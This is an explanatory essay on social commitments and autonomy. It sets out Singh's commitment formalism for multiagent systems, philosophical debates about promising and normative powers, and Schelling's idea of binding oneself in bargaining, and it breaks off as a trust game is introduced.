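# Social Commitments and Agent Autonomy: How Binding Oneself to Others Limits Later Choice

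## What is a social commitment, and what is an agent's autonomy?

A social commitment is a relation in which one agent owes it to another to ensure that some condition comes about. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals: a person, an organisation or a program. Promises are the most familiar source of social commitments, but offers and contracts also create them. Autonomy, broadly, is an agent's control over its own goals and choices. A promise limits that control because the agent can no longer decide the matter as if it had said nothing. Philosophers study the subject within the theory of promising, and game theorists study it as a question of strategy. Computer scientists came to it through multiagent systems, in which programs that serve different owners have to interact.

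Suppose a seller promises a buyer on Monday that a parcel will arrive by Friday. Before promising, the seller was free to ship the parcel the following week or not at all. Afterwards, the buyer may rely on the delivery, complain if the parcel doesn't arrive, or release the seller from the promise.

### Intentions and social commitments

Suppose the seller had promised nothing and had only decided, on Monday, to get the parcel there by Friday. That would be an intention, a private commitment to a course of action, owed to nobody else. If the seller changed plans on Wednesday, nobody would have grounds for complaint. Alonso (2024) points out in *A Hybrid View of Commitment* that people use the word "commitment" both when someone is faithful to a promise and when someone is determined to stick to a goal.

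AI research on commitment began with the private kind. In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque analysed an agent's commitment in terms of when it may drop a goal. An agent has what they call a persistent goal if it wants something to become true, believes that it is not yet true, and will not give up the goal until it believes either that the goal has been achieved or that it never will be. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* describes such an agent as "fanatically committed", and contrasts it with an agent whose commitment is relativized, meaning that it may also drop the goal when it believes certain other conditions hold. A fanatically committed seller would keep trying to deliver a parcel until it believed that the parcel had arrived or never would. One with a relativized commitment might also stop if it came to believe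 that the buyer had lost interest. In both cases, whether the commitment lasts depends on the seller's own beliefs, and the buyer has no say.

This was not enough once researchers began studying organisations of many agents in the 1980s. They first tried to build commitments between agents out of mutual beliefs and intentions, as the computer scientist Singh recounts in *Commitments in multiagent systems*. A mutual belief that the parcel will arrive requires that seller and buyer both believe it, that each believes the other believes it, and so on without end. Singh objects that a promise needs none of this. A buyer who never trusted the seller can still complain on Saturday. Mutual belief is also fragile, since a doubt even at the hundredth level of nesting would end it, while the promise would still hold. And programs that exchange messages with unpredictable delays cannot in general reach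 mutual belief, although people make binding offers by post and email every day.

Singh argued in *Social and Psychological Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (1991) that the two kinds of commitment are related but that researchers must not conflate them. In 1995, Cristiano Castelfranchi, who brought ideas from social psychology to the field, treated social commitment as a relation between one agent and another. From here on, "commitment" alone means social commitment.

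### Singh's definition

The formulation on which most later work in the field builds comes from Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*. A commitment is a relation with four places:

C(x, y, G, p)

In C(x, y, G, p), x is the debtor, the agent that owes the commitment to y, the creditor. G is the context, the group within which the commitment arises, and p is the discharge condition, which fulfils the commitment when it becomes true. If the sale takes place on an online marketplace, the seller's promise is written C(seller, buyer, marketplace, the parcel has arrived by Friday).

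The discharge condition is a state of affairs, not an action, so the seller may drive the parcel over, hire a courier or ask a friend. Whether the condition holds depends on the facts, not on whether either party thinks it holds. Singh allows conditions about beliefs, but a commitment to "the parcel has arrived" is different from a commitment to "the buyer believes that the parcel has arrived", and different events would fulfil them.

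The context is the least obvious part of the formula. Earlier accounts used the word for a list of exceptions. For example, someone may owe a friend the loan of a car, but not if the friend is drunk. Singh adds a social element by treating the context as an agent that supplies the norms for the commitment and resolves disputes between debtor and creditor. A marketplace acts as the context when it closes the account of a seller who never ships.

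Singh lists six operations on commitments.

| Operation | Effect | Who performs it | In the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Brings the commitment into being | The debtor, typically by taking on a role or following a policy | The seller promises delivery by Friday |
| Discharge | Fulfils the commitment | The debtor, through the act that makes the condition true | The parcel arrives on Thursday |
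| Cancel | Ends the commitment by the debtor's own act | The debtor, subject to the rules of the context | The seller withdraws on Wednesday |
| Release | Frees the debtor, with neither success nor failure | The creditor or the context | The buyer no longer wants the parcel |
| Delegate | Puts a new debtor in place of the old one | The new debtor or the context | Another shop takes over the order |
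| Assign | Puts a new creditor in place of the old one | The present creditor, if authorised, or the context | The buyer passes the order to a neighbour |

Discharge differs from the other five, which an agent can usually perform by saying the right words in the right circumstances. A seller, for example, cannot deliver a parcel by declaring it delivered. Words can discharge a commitment only when it is a commitment to say something, such as a promise to apologise.

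Researchers have since extended the scheme. *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023), for example, formalises commitments to keep a condition true over time, such as a seller's commitment to keep a parcel frozen throughout its journey. The survey of earlier work in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) shows that the vocabulary is still used for programs that act for different companies.

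### Conditions, deadlines and violation

Sellers usually promise delivery on a condition, such as "if you pay by Wednesday, the parcel will arrive by Friday". In *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, Singh (2008) treats this conditional form as basic. A commitment has an antecedent (payment by Wednesday) and a consequent (arrival by Friday), and an unconditional promise is the special case in which the antecedent is true from the start.

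Because a commitment has a condition, we need to define when it is in force against the debtor. Chopra and Singh (2015) define four terms for this in *Cupid*, a language for specifying commitments. A commitment is *detached* once its antecedent holds, as when the buyer has paid and the seller now owes delivery unconditionally. It is *discharged* once its consequent holds. It is *violated* if it is detached, has not been discharged and never will be. It *expires* if the antecedent has not come true and never will, as when Wednesday passes without payment. The seller then owes nothing and has not violated the commitment.

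The word "never" accounts for deadlines. On Tuesday, the statement "the parcel has arrived by Friday" is false but may still become true. If Friday ends without a parcel, the statement can never become true, and a seller who has been paid is then in violation. A seller who is running late on Thursday evening is not yet in violation.

A seller who ships before being paid has still discharged the commitment. Whether the buyer then owes money is a separate matter, because a commitment binds only the party who makes it. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) gives the example of a merchant who commits to providing a coffee for $9, which does not commit the customer to paying $9 for a coffee. In its account, if the seller cancels before the buyer has paid, the commitment terminates. Cancelling after payment violates the commitment, although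 the buyer can still release the seller without any breach.

### Commitments and goals

A seller can be committed to delivering by Friday without having the goal of doing so. Cooperative agents usually adopt the matching goal, but the definition of a commitment does not require it. A goal is part of one agent's private state, and the agent may consider it for a while before pursuing it, whereas a commitment is part of the state shared by at least two agents and is active as soon as it is created.

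Singh's best-known illustration is an airline that sells 120 tickets for an aeroplane with 100 seats. The airline has a commitment to each ticket holder, but it cannot have the goal of getting all 120 on board, since they would not fit. It expects some passengers to miss the flight. If 20 do, it has broken no commitment, and if more than 100 turn up, it compensates those left behind and still gains on average. Singh adds that the airline need not be deceiving anyone, because it may have good evidence that no more than 100 will come.

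Even if the airline has 120 goals, each of the form "board this passenger if a seat is free", those goals differ from what it owes, because the tickets contain no such condition. An agent can also have a goal without a matching commitment. The seller may badly want to double the year's sales without owing that to anyone.

Outsiders can judge a commitment without knowing what an agent thinks if the commitment is defined separately from the agent's beliefs and goals. Singh gives the example of a trustworthy friend who promises a lift to the airport but doesn't appear, perhaps because of an emergency. The friend has violated a commitment, though with an excuse, and the traveller can establish this from the friend's absence. If the commitment's existence depended on the friend's beliefs and goals, the traveller would have to investigate those first. Programs from different makers usually can't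 do this, because they have no access to one another's internal workings.

The debtor's goals still matter to anyone deciding how far to rely on a commitment. Singh accepts that a commitment is more likely to be effective when the debtor is competent and shares the goal. In an extreme case, the debtor has no means of keeping the promise. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from Singh's definition, with the user as creditor, and studies chatbots that give replies such as "I will remind you tomorrow" but cannot run again until the user writes.

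### One's own word and imposed obligation

The seller owes delivery because the seller said so. Other duties don't depend on what the seller says. For example, a statute may require a warning label on every parcel that contains a battery. Singh's 1999 notation does not distinguish between these two kinds of duty. It covers taboos, which bind every member of a group, arise without anyone stating them, and cannot be cancelled, released or delegated. It also covers the duties of a role, and a role may be involuntary. Singh notes that each agent in a caste society receives a role automatically and can leave it only by dying, and that most multiagent systems in use at the time were similar.

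In the later essay, Singh holds that every commitment can be traced causally to something the debtor communicated, whereas a designer or an authority can impose an obligation by fiat. The causal path may be indirect. If the seller agreed to a 30-day returns rule on joining the marketplace, a buyer's request to return the parcel creates a new commitment for the seller, even though the seller says nothing further. But one agent cannot commit another that has communicated no agreement of its own.

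Chopra and Singh show that a carelessly drafted commitment can break this rule. One such commitment is "for any price and any item, if the customer pays that price for that item, the merchant will deliver it". The customer chooses both the price and the item, so a customer who paid one cent for a piano would be owed a piano. Chopra and Singh object that this violates the merchant's autonomy. They fix it by adding the merchant's own offer to the antecedent, so that the merchant will deliver if it has offered the item at a price and the customer pays that price.

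Theorists disagree about whether the creditor must also agree. Castelfranchi holds that a commitment exists only once the creditor accepts it. Otherwise, he worries, an agent could "commit" to harming someone, and a threat would count as a commitment. Singh thinks the debtor's word is enough. A shop's offer is valid before the customer has responded, and a theory that requires acceptance cannot explain what the shop owes in the meantime. As for threats, he replies that an unwilling creditor can ignore the commitment or release the debtor from it. Singh's argument about offers is persuasive, but his reply about threats is less convincing because it still makes the threatened party the "creditor" of a harm and leaves them to decline it. On both views, the debtor must have spoken, which is the requirement that bears on the debtor's autonomy.

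### Three senses of autonomy

Current work on AI agents often uses "autonomy" to mean something narrower than control over goals and choices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several similar scales, one of which ends with the user as only an observer. These scales measure supervision, so a program that dispatches parcels all night unsupervised scores high even if it has no influence over its purpose and no authority to promise a customer anything. Three other senses of autonomy matter for its relation to commitment.

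One meaning of autonomy is *choosing one's own goals*. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) gives this as the meaning in philosophy and traces the word to the Greek for giving oneself the law. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) vary whether an AI system generates its own goals, free from outside control. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) calls this motivational autonomy, as opposed to merely executive autonomy.

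A promise has little effect on this. The seller presumably had their own reasons for promising Friday delivery, such as making the sale, and still has them after promising. The promise does not give the seller a new desire either, as the example of the overbooking airline shows. It does affect the seller's plans, because a seller who intends to keep the promise must now make room for the delivery.

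Autonomy can also mean *having many options open*. In least-commitment planning, an approach from the 1970s, a planning program should leave as many of an agent's options open as it can, for as long as it can. Singh observes that for an agent on its own, the fewer commitments the better.

A promise narrows what an agent can do without breaking it, but makes nothing physically impossible. The seller can still drive the van to the beach on Friday. A loosely worded promise rules out fewer options than an exact one. Singh describes a merchant who owes a customer a certain type of cello string. The merchant may send the oldest one in stock, the newest, or one from the top rack because the ladder is already there. Had the merchant promised the oldest string, it would have to track the age of its stock and could not switch to a better way of running the storeroom. Regimentation, which means building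 a system so that breaking a rule is impossible, goes further than any promise because it removes the forbidden options themselves.

The remaining sense of autonomy is *having the right to decide*, which is a matter of authority. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) counts an AI system as autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, even if its goals originally came from outside. A mandate is an authorisation to act on someone's behalf that this person can revoke.

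This is where a promise makes its most definite change. Two of the four terms that Singh's 1999 paper borrows from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld describe the change. A *claim* is what one agent can demand of another, and a *privilege* is freedom from another's claim. In Singh's notation, the buyer's claim to delivery simply is the seller's commitment:

Claim(buyer, seller, delivery) = C(seller, buyer, G, delivery)

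The seller's privilege of not delivering is the absence of that claim:

Privilege(seller, buyer, non-delivery) = not Claim(buyer, seller, delivery)

Before Monday the commitment did not exist, so the buyer had no claim and the seller was free, with respect to the buyer, to keep the parcel. The promise makes the first line true of the pair and so ends the seller's privilege of keeping the parcel. It also gives the buyer the power to release the seller. The promise concerns only this parcel and this buyer, so the seller remains as free as before towards everybody else.

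If the seller could take the privilege back at any moment, the buyer would have gained very little. Singh sees a difficulty here for any theory of commitment. Agents sometimes cannot keep their commitments, and circumstances change, so in most settings agents "must retain some autonomy beyond their commitments". A seller who could never withdraw, for example, would still be bound to Friday after a flood had closed the road. Yet agents should not cancel commitments arbitrarily, because that would "subvert their very purpose". If the seller could withdraw whenever a better customer called, the buyer would have learned on Monday only what the seller then intended, and the social commitment would be no more than an intention.

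## Does binding oneself surrender autonomy or exercise it?

A seller who has promised delivery by Friday no longer has the right to decide whether to deliver. Some philosophers say the seller has given up a piece of autonomy. Others say the seller has used it, much as an owner uses property by giving some of it away. A third group doubts that anyone can create an obligation just by announcing one, and looks for another source of the seller's obligation.

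The modern dispute starts with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's essay *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes at length. For Hart, a promise gives the promisee "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will in one specific matter. If a seller promises to deliver a parcel, the buyer now decides whether the seller must deliver it. Hart separates having a right from what it is right to do, so a buyer who no longer wants the parcel but insists on delivery out of spite may be behaving badly but is still entitled to insist.

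Hart calls rights of this kind special rights because they arise from dealings between particular people. According to Pomona College teaching notes on Hart, a person who invokes a special right gives a reason for an exception to everyone's equal right to be free. Of the three senses of autonomy, Hart is concerned with the right to decide, and he describes a promise as moving a small part of that right from one person to another.

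This doesn't explain why anyone can make such a transfer. Philosophers call this ability a normative power, meaning the power to change what someone is obliged to do by declaring the change. In the 2025 draft *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, Murphy traces the phrase to a 1972 exchange between the legal philosophers Neil MacCormick and Joseph Raz.

### Why have a power to bind oneself?

Raz's answer is that the power gives people more control over their lives. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he compares promises with decisions. Someone who decides to write a symphony rules out other ways of spending the year, and can then plan the months of work that a symphony takes. A promise also opens some options by closing others, but it does so between people. By giving up the option of not delivering, the seller lets the buyer rely on the delivery, and a sale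 becomes possible that neither could have arranged alone. The argument runs as follows:

1. If people can bind themselves to others, they can shape their lives in ways otherwise closed to them, through cooperation and through relationships that presuppose trust.
2. It is therefore desirable that people should have this power.
3. If it is desirable that people should be able to bind themselves by saying so, then they are able to.
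4. So people can bind themselves by promising.

Critics have concentrated on the third premise, but even someone who accepts it may question a promise that closes more options than it opens. Raz's case rests on the value of having the power to promise. A few bad promises don't disprove that value, but it is less clear why it should give anyone a reason to keep a bad promise. Raz (2014), *Is There a Reason to Keep Promises?*, takes up a closely related difficulty. The reasons that promises create are content-independent, meaning that the seller has a reason to deliver because of the promise, whatever the merits of delivering. Raz changed his account of where such reasons come from, and a reply to him, *Is There Value in Keeping a Promise?*, argues that both the old and new accounts face significant difficulties.

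Raz's argument is mainly about autonomy as having options over a whole life. Another defense of promising appeals to the right to decide. Kraus (2009), quoted in *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (2018), describes a "personal sovereignty" conception of autonomy, on which we hold people to their promises out of respect for their right to make commitments as they see fit. On this conception, telling the seller on Wednesday that Monday's promise doesn't count would be disrespectful, because it treats the seller as someone whose word cannot change anything.

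Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, begins with friends and families, where she thinks most theories of promising finish. She first asks us to imagine people with complete authority over their own bodies and homes but no ability to share it. No guest could rightfully come in, and no dentist could touch a tooth. She finds this so impoverished a form of autonomy that any plausible account must include the power to consent, and she argues in parallel for the power to promise:

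1. An autonomous life requires the opportunity for meaningful, moral relations with others.
2. Such relations depend on people's being able to make binding promises.
3. So the right of autonomy must include the power to make them.

She supports the second premise with a story about two friends in a world without promises. A badly wants to move to a certain city, but only if B moves too. B currently intends to go, but has attractive alternatives and will know more about them later. Both are truthful, and both know that B's stated intention leaves B free to reconsider. This leaves A more exposed than B. If A starts preparing, the effort may be wasted, and if A withdraws to avoid disappointment, both may lose the move that would have been best for them. A might offer B favours to make the move more attractive, threaten to make staying less attractive, or keep arguing for the city long after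 B is tired of the subject. Shiffrin thinks each of these would damage a friendship between equals if it went on for long. If B could promise to move, the conversation could stop, because B would have given A the right to decide the matter. B could do this without agreeing that the city was the best choice.

Shiffrin's story assumes a world in which people have no duty to protect those who rely on their stated intentions. She argues separately that any such duty would depend on the same power that promising does. Murphy is not convinced that close relationships need promises, rather than concern for each other's interests, including the interest in not being let down after relying on someone. A considerate B would give weight to A's preparations, but the decision would still be B's, and A would have no standing to insist. Shiffrin gives a good explanation of why A would want that standing.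 It is harder to establish that every decent friendship needs it. She is again defending the right to decide, on the understanding that this right would be worth little if its holder could never share it.

### Predicting and promising

Raz and Shiffrin both value promises for what they make possible. In *A simple theory of promising*, Owens (2006) argues that people also want the authority a promise gives them for its own sake. He opposes theories on which promises exist to inform people about what others will do. His main evidence is a comparison between promising an action and merely predicting it.

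In one of his examples, an organiser has hired a coach to take people to an anti-war demonstration on Saturday and wants to know whether to keep a seat for a friend. The friend is still reading the newspapers and hasn't finally decided, but says on Friday that a change of mind is unlikely and that it would be reasonable to keep the seat. The friend must make this prediction sincerely and on good grounds, and must warn the organiser if Saturday's papers change the friend's mind, but has no duty to attend. If the friend had promised to attend, a timely warning would not have been enough.

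Owens uses a second case to argue that firmer information is not what makes a promise bind more tightly. You will enjoy a party only if I stay away, and I assure you that I will, because my doctor says a vaccine will keep me in bed for 48 hours. You are relieved that a medical fact, rather than my fickle intentions, will keep me away. If the doctor turns out to be wrong, I may owe you a warning, but I may still go to the party. A promise to stay away would have bound me to do so, even if it had been weaker evidence than the doctor's forecast.

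People can also decline to promise without weakening the information they give. Someone can sensibly say, "I have decided to go, and you can plan on it, but I'm not promising," and this removes the obligation to go. But someone who makes a prediction can't escape responsibility for the belief it produces without taking the prediction back.

Owens explains these differences by what he calls an authority interest, an interest in having the right to determine what someone does. He imagines a driver who is happy to give a colleague a lift home but refuses to promise it. The driver has no doubts about the lift but doesn't want to be in the colleague's power. The colleague may decide not to press for a promise, knowing that resentment at being bound would make the lift less likely. If a promise transfers authority, that explains why a warning cannot replace performance, because a promisor who could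 change plans after giving notice would still have the authority to decide. It also explains why nobody promises by accident. Owens describes a man who goes through a wedding ceremony believing that it is a rehearsal and that the woman beside him is standing in for his fiancée. However convincing he looked, he is not morally bound to her, because he could transfer part of his authority over his own life only by exercising that authority.

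Of the views considered so far, this one fits the right to decide most closely, and it gives that right to both parties. The promisor may refuse to give it up, and people can trade authority in matters they care little about for authority in matters they care about more. The weak point is the claim that people want authority over others for its own sake. Murphy reports that he doesn't seem to have such an interest. Owens's example of the driver shows convincingly that people mind losing authority over themselves, but it is less obvious that the colleague wants authority over the driver for any reason beyond getting home. Owens allows that people accept promises for all sorts of reasons, and claims only that the practice exists because of their interest in authority itself.

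### Wolff's case against promising to obey

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff looked at the same transfer and thought it a forfeiture. Wolff (1970), in *In Defense of Anarchism*, wanted to know whether any state could have a right to its citizens' obedience. Following Kant, he took autonomy to be submission to laws that one has made for oneself. Autonomous people may listen to advice, and may do what somebody tells them to, but they make the final decision about what they should do. His argument can be set out in four steps:

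1. Anyone with free choice and the capacity to reason has a duty to take responsibility for their actions, which includes trying to determine what they ought to do.
2. To obey someone is to do what they say because they say it.
3. People who promise to obey have therefore undertaken to act without determining for themselves whether what they are told to do is good.
4. So they forfeit their autonomy in the matters the promise covers, though they remain responsible for what they do.

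The second step still leaves autonomy compatible with a good deal of compliance. Wolff describes a passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's orders about the lifeboats because disobedience would cause dangerous confusion. This passenger isn't obeying in Wolff's sense, and would do the same if another passenger had started giving orders and the rest had followed.

Wolff accepts that promises bind. He says that citizens who promise to abide by majority rule acquire an obligation, and that the state then has a right to command them. But he objects that they forfeit their autonomy by promising, and he calls the result "voluntary slavery". He also grants that forfeiture comes in degrees and may be sensible. Patients who put themselves in a doctor's hands give up their independent judgement only about their health, and he wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever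 reasonable not to do this.

Wolff and Owens agree on much of what happens when someone promises to obey, but they disagree about the nature of the right to decide. Owens thinks a person may trade it, while Wolff thinks it comes with a duty to use it, so people who hand it over have neglected that duty even if they did so freely. Someone who thinks of autonomy only as a right will find Wolff's first premise too strong. Wolff acknowledges in his preface that he has taken an entire ethical theory for granted.

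### Narrow promises, open-ended promises and slavery

If promising to obey the state forfeits autonomy, then promising to meet a friend for lunch seems to forfeit it too. The political philosopher A. John Simmons raised this objection to Wolff, and Ward's *Never Trust a Wolff?* tries to answer it. One possible response is to accept the conclusion. William Godwin, an eighteenth-century anarchist, thought that we should ultimately reject promising altogether, because a promise may stop us from choosing the best action when the time comes. But Godwin's worry, as Ward points out, is about good outcomes, whereas Wolff should worry about the promise's effect on autonomy.

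Ward's own answer borrows the idea of a "wild-card" promise from Jeffrey Reiman, another of Wolff's critics. This is a promise to do whatever somebody else later specifies. A promise to meet a friend for lunch settles what I must do, but if I promise to obey the law, the state decides what I must do and claims the right to change it afterwards. Ward concludes that a promise to obey the state is void from the start, while ordinary promises still bind. The distinction is useful, but the conclusion doesn't fit what Wolff wrote. He held that such a promise does create an obligation, and that the person who makes it loses autonomy.

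Even a narrow promise limits later choice. By Friday the seller may think that delivering is a mistake, but must deliver anyway. Wolff's definition of autonomy doesn't require people to decide everything afresh at the moment of action. If it did, every promise would reduce autonomy. Someone acting on Friday can be following a law they made for themselves on Monday, and Wolff says that people who have committed themselves to a principle will recognise its force when it becomes inconvenient. In a later book, which Ward quotes, Wolff went further and held that moral obligations between people arise from freely chosen contractual commitments, so it would be odd for him to object to promises as such.

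Many promises are neither narrow nor wholly open-ended. Ward mentions a common one, "I promise to let you decide what we do tomorrow evening", which, read literally, would cover robbing a bank. Wolff's discussion of arbitration suggests where to draw a line. Suppose a community votes unanimously for principles of compulsory arbitration, and a board applying them later rules against a member. Wolff holds that the member must accept the ruling, whatever it is, and remains autonomous, because the principles came from the member's own will. By this test, a seller keeps its autonomy if it accepts a marketplace's published rules on returns, even when it loses a dispute, but not if it agrees to whatever rules the marketplace may adopt in future.

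The most extreme case is a contract to become a slave. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that society should generally leave people's voluntary choices alone, but that neither law nor public opinion should enforce this contract. For Mill, the reason to respect people's voluntary choices is regard for their liberty. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all use of his liberty after that single act, so regard for liberty cannot be a reason to uphold the sale.

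Mill's argument is about whether others should enforce a slavery contract. It does not apply to ordinary promises, since he recognises that life constantly requires people to give up some of their freedom. He also does not claim that submitting to a master is impossible. Rousseau had written that a man cannot become a slave even by his own choice. Wolff agrees only in the sense that slaves remain morally responsible for what they do, because he thinks people can put themselves in a position of mindless obedience.

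Mill and Wolff also object to different features of slavery. Someone who promises to obey another person in everything for one day still has the rest of a lifetime in which to be free, so Mill's reason for refusing to enforce a slavery contract applies weakly, if at all. Wolff's objection applies in full for that day. A promise never to sell the family house is permanent but narrow, and should trouble neither of them much.

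Defenders of promising have their own reasons to reject slavery contracts. Raz values the power to promise because it widens a person's control over their life, and permanently closing every option cannot do that. Shiffrin wants promises to protect relations between equals, and a slave and a master are not equals. Owens's account has more trouble, because a slavery contract gives the master the kind of authority that Owens says people want. He can reply that people have reason to yield authority in some matters to gain it in others, and that a slave has no other matters left in which to gain it.

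### Can anyone create an obligation by saying so?

So far everyone has assumed that the seller's words can create an obligation. David Hume, in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), called this "one of the most mysterious and incomprehensible operations that can possibly be imagined" and compared it to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words change bread into the body of Christ (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

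Hume argued that the obligation to keep promises must be a human invention. Parents have a duty to care for their children, but they would be naturally inclined to do so even if nobody had ever mentioned a duty. We have no such inclination to keep promises, so without the belief that we ought to keep them, we would have no motive to. People are mostly selfish and generous only to a few, so a farmer will not help with a neighbour's harvest in the hope of gratitude. Everyone gains from a convention under which people who use certain words do what they promised, and everyone can see that the others gain too. People therefore first keep their word out of self-interest. A moral feeling in favour of doing so comes later, with help from education and politicians.

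Owens replies that Hume's explanation makes promises unnecessary among decent people. If neighbours can count on each other to return favours, announcing an intention to help is enough to get both harvests in. Yet it is far from obvious that such people would stop making promises. The reply shows that coordinating selfish people cannot be the only purpose of promising. But Hume could accept this and say that a convention that began for one purpose now serves others.

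Before Hume, Thomas Hobbes attributed the force of promises to fear. He argued that words alone are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger, so where no common power can compel performance, an agreement in which each side trusts the other to perform later becomes void on any reasonable suspicion. Under a government, whoever agreed to perform first must do so. Hobbes also thought that a promisor lays aside a right by a voluntary declaration. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the declaration makes something a promise, while fear of the consequences of breaking it gives it force. Woods, in *The Normative Force of Promising*, defends a modern relative of these views, in which breaking a promise makes one liable to blame, and people have reason to keep promises because they want to avoid blame. Any such account has difficulty explaining how a promise binds an agent that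 doesn't care about blame or punishment.

If Hobbes is right about what gives promises their force, the seller can still go to the beach on Friday but will suffer for it. On this view, autonomy depends on what options a person has and the consequences of taking them. The same is true on Hume's view, where the convention of promising gives everyone more useful bargains to choose from.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon tries to derive promissory obligation from the expectations that people create in one another, without relying on a special power or a convention. His Principle F applies when A intentionally leads B to expect that A will do something unless B agrees otherwise. A must know that B wants this assurance, aim to give it, and have good reason to think it has worked, and both must know all of this about each other. A is then obligated to do it unless B consents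 to A's not doing it or A has some special justification. The principle protects B's interest in being able to count on A. It also leaves A free to talk about plans without being bound by them, since A can add that the plan may change.

Critics have found Scanlon's account circular. The buyer's best reason for expecting the parcel is that the seller will be obligated to send it, but on Scanlon's account that obligation does not exist until the buyer expects the parcel. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace (2003) argued that only a convention could create the buyer's initial expectation. Shiffrin instead drops the requirement that the promisee believe the promise. Scanlon himself had discussed a friend who borrows money so often without repaying it that nobody believes his promises any more. Shiffrin says that if this friend sincerely promises again, he owes the money because he promised. Otherwise,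 people with a bad record could never bind themselves, and so could never show that they had become trustworthy. This is a serious objection to the belief requirement for anyone who thinks of promising as part of autonomy, since people would lose the power to promise when they most needed it.

### The argument from desirability

Defenders of normative powers have tried to make them less mysterious. Shiffrin points out that consent also changes what people may do, merely because someone has expressed a wish to change it, and that nobody finds consent magical. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers*, stresses communication: if I promise to wash your car tomorrow, I transfer to you the right to control what I do only if you understand what I am doing. Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, suggests that uttering a promise is part of what the obligation consists in, rather than its cause,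 perhaps against the background of a more basic fact about what one must do if one has promised. This removes the appearance of magic, but a skeptic will want to know why the more basic fact holds.

Murphy thinks that Raz never gives a good answer to that question. He sides with Hume, and cites Jed Lewinsohn's paper *The "Natural Unintelligibility" of Normative Powers* (2024) as a more ambitious defence of Hume's position. Murphy accepts powers that come from rules. A dean can suspend students if the university's rules allow it, even if it would be better for a committee to decide. Raz holds that where there are no rules, showing that a power is desirable is enough to show that it exists. Murphy replies that we cannot infer that something is true from the fact that it would be good if it were true.

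Murphy tests the inference on two farmers. On Sunday, Kurt agrees to help Bert on Monday, and Bert agrees to help Kurt on Tuesday. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew can help on Tuesday, and calls off the deal. Bert has lost nothing and has had no chance to make other plans. Considering just the two farmers, Murphy sees no sense in which binding Kurt is desirable for both. It becomes desirable only if we consider how everyone benefits from a general practice of keeping agreements, and then we are reasoning like legislators, who can put a rule into force as moral philosophers cannot.

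Defenders of the inference have several replies. When another critic raised a similar objection in 1989, Raz answered that a limited form of the inference is standard in ethics. For example, it is good that people give to charity, so, other things being equal, they have a duty to. Murphy answers that people might give because they believe they have a duty, and they could believe this whether or not the duty existed. Thomas Nagel suggested that the inference can't prove there is an afterlife but might be acceptable when its conclusion is moral. Daniele Bruno defended it at length in 2022. David Owens, in *Bound by Convention* (2022), relies on existing practices and allows that the value of an obligation can show that we have it. As Murphy describes this view, however, having an obligation implies nothing about what one has reason to do. Such an obligation would be of little use to a buyer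 unless the seller had some other reason to fulfill it. Murphy's case against the inference seems to me stronger than these replies, but that alone doesn't refute Shiffrin, who argues that the power is necessary, not merely that it would be good to have.

Gary Watson also argues from necessity. He says that seeing people as autonomous means recognising that each has a say over how others may treat them and what others may claim from them, and that promising is one way to exercise that say. Murphy accepts this for consent. A right over one's own body just is a right to decide who may touch it, so autonomy without consent makes no sense to him. But a host can ask an invited guest to leave, whereas a promisor cannot back out without the promisee's permission. Murphy can easily imagine creatures who choose freely and consent to things but cannot bind their future selves, and he sees no reason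 to deny that they are autonomous. They would have less autonomy than we do in the sense that they have fewer options, as people with less money do.

That reply separates two of the senses of autonomy. If Murphy is right, the right to decide does not include the power to promise, but Raz's point about options is still a reason for people to create and maintain a convention of promising. A marketplace can create one for its members through rules that give sellers the power to bind themselves, and under those rules the seller owes delivery to the buyer in particular.

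The two sides still differ over a buyer who has made no plans around the parcel and loses nothing when the seller backs out. Murphy thinks we owe something to people we have led to rely on us, with or without a convention. If someone lowers a rope to a person on a beach, and that person waits for it instead of running from the tide, the one holding the rope must not let go. He thinks breaking a promise usually seems to wrong the promisee because most promises invite reliance. In his view, a buyer who has not relied on the promise has a complaint under the marketplace's rules but not automatically a moral one. Hart and Owens think even this buyer has a moral complaint, because the seller has taken back a decision that belonged to the buyer.

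## Why would an agent choose to have fewer options?

An agent might choose to have fewer options because other agents decide how to treat it partly by predicting what it will do. If it gives up an option, their predictions change, and they may treat it better than if it had kept the option. This reason for making commitments applies even to agents that care only about their own payoffs, and it doesn't depend on promises creating moral obligations.

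In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) wrote that, paradoxically, the ability to constrain an opponent may depend on "the power to bind oneself". He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, though not the book itself.

In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. At any higher price, the buyer would now gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. The buyer is therefore better off refusing any higher price, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

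The buyer gains here at the seller's expense, but commitments can also help both sides. Schelling points out that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but few people would lend money to a company or sign a contract with it if they could not take it to court.

### A trust game

Suppose A is a buyer who can pay in advance or stay out of the deal, and B is the seller. Once paid, B can deliver, so that both gain, or keep the money and send nothing.

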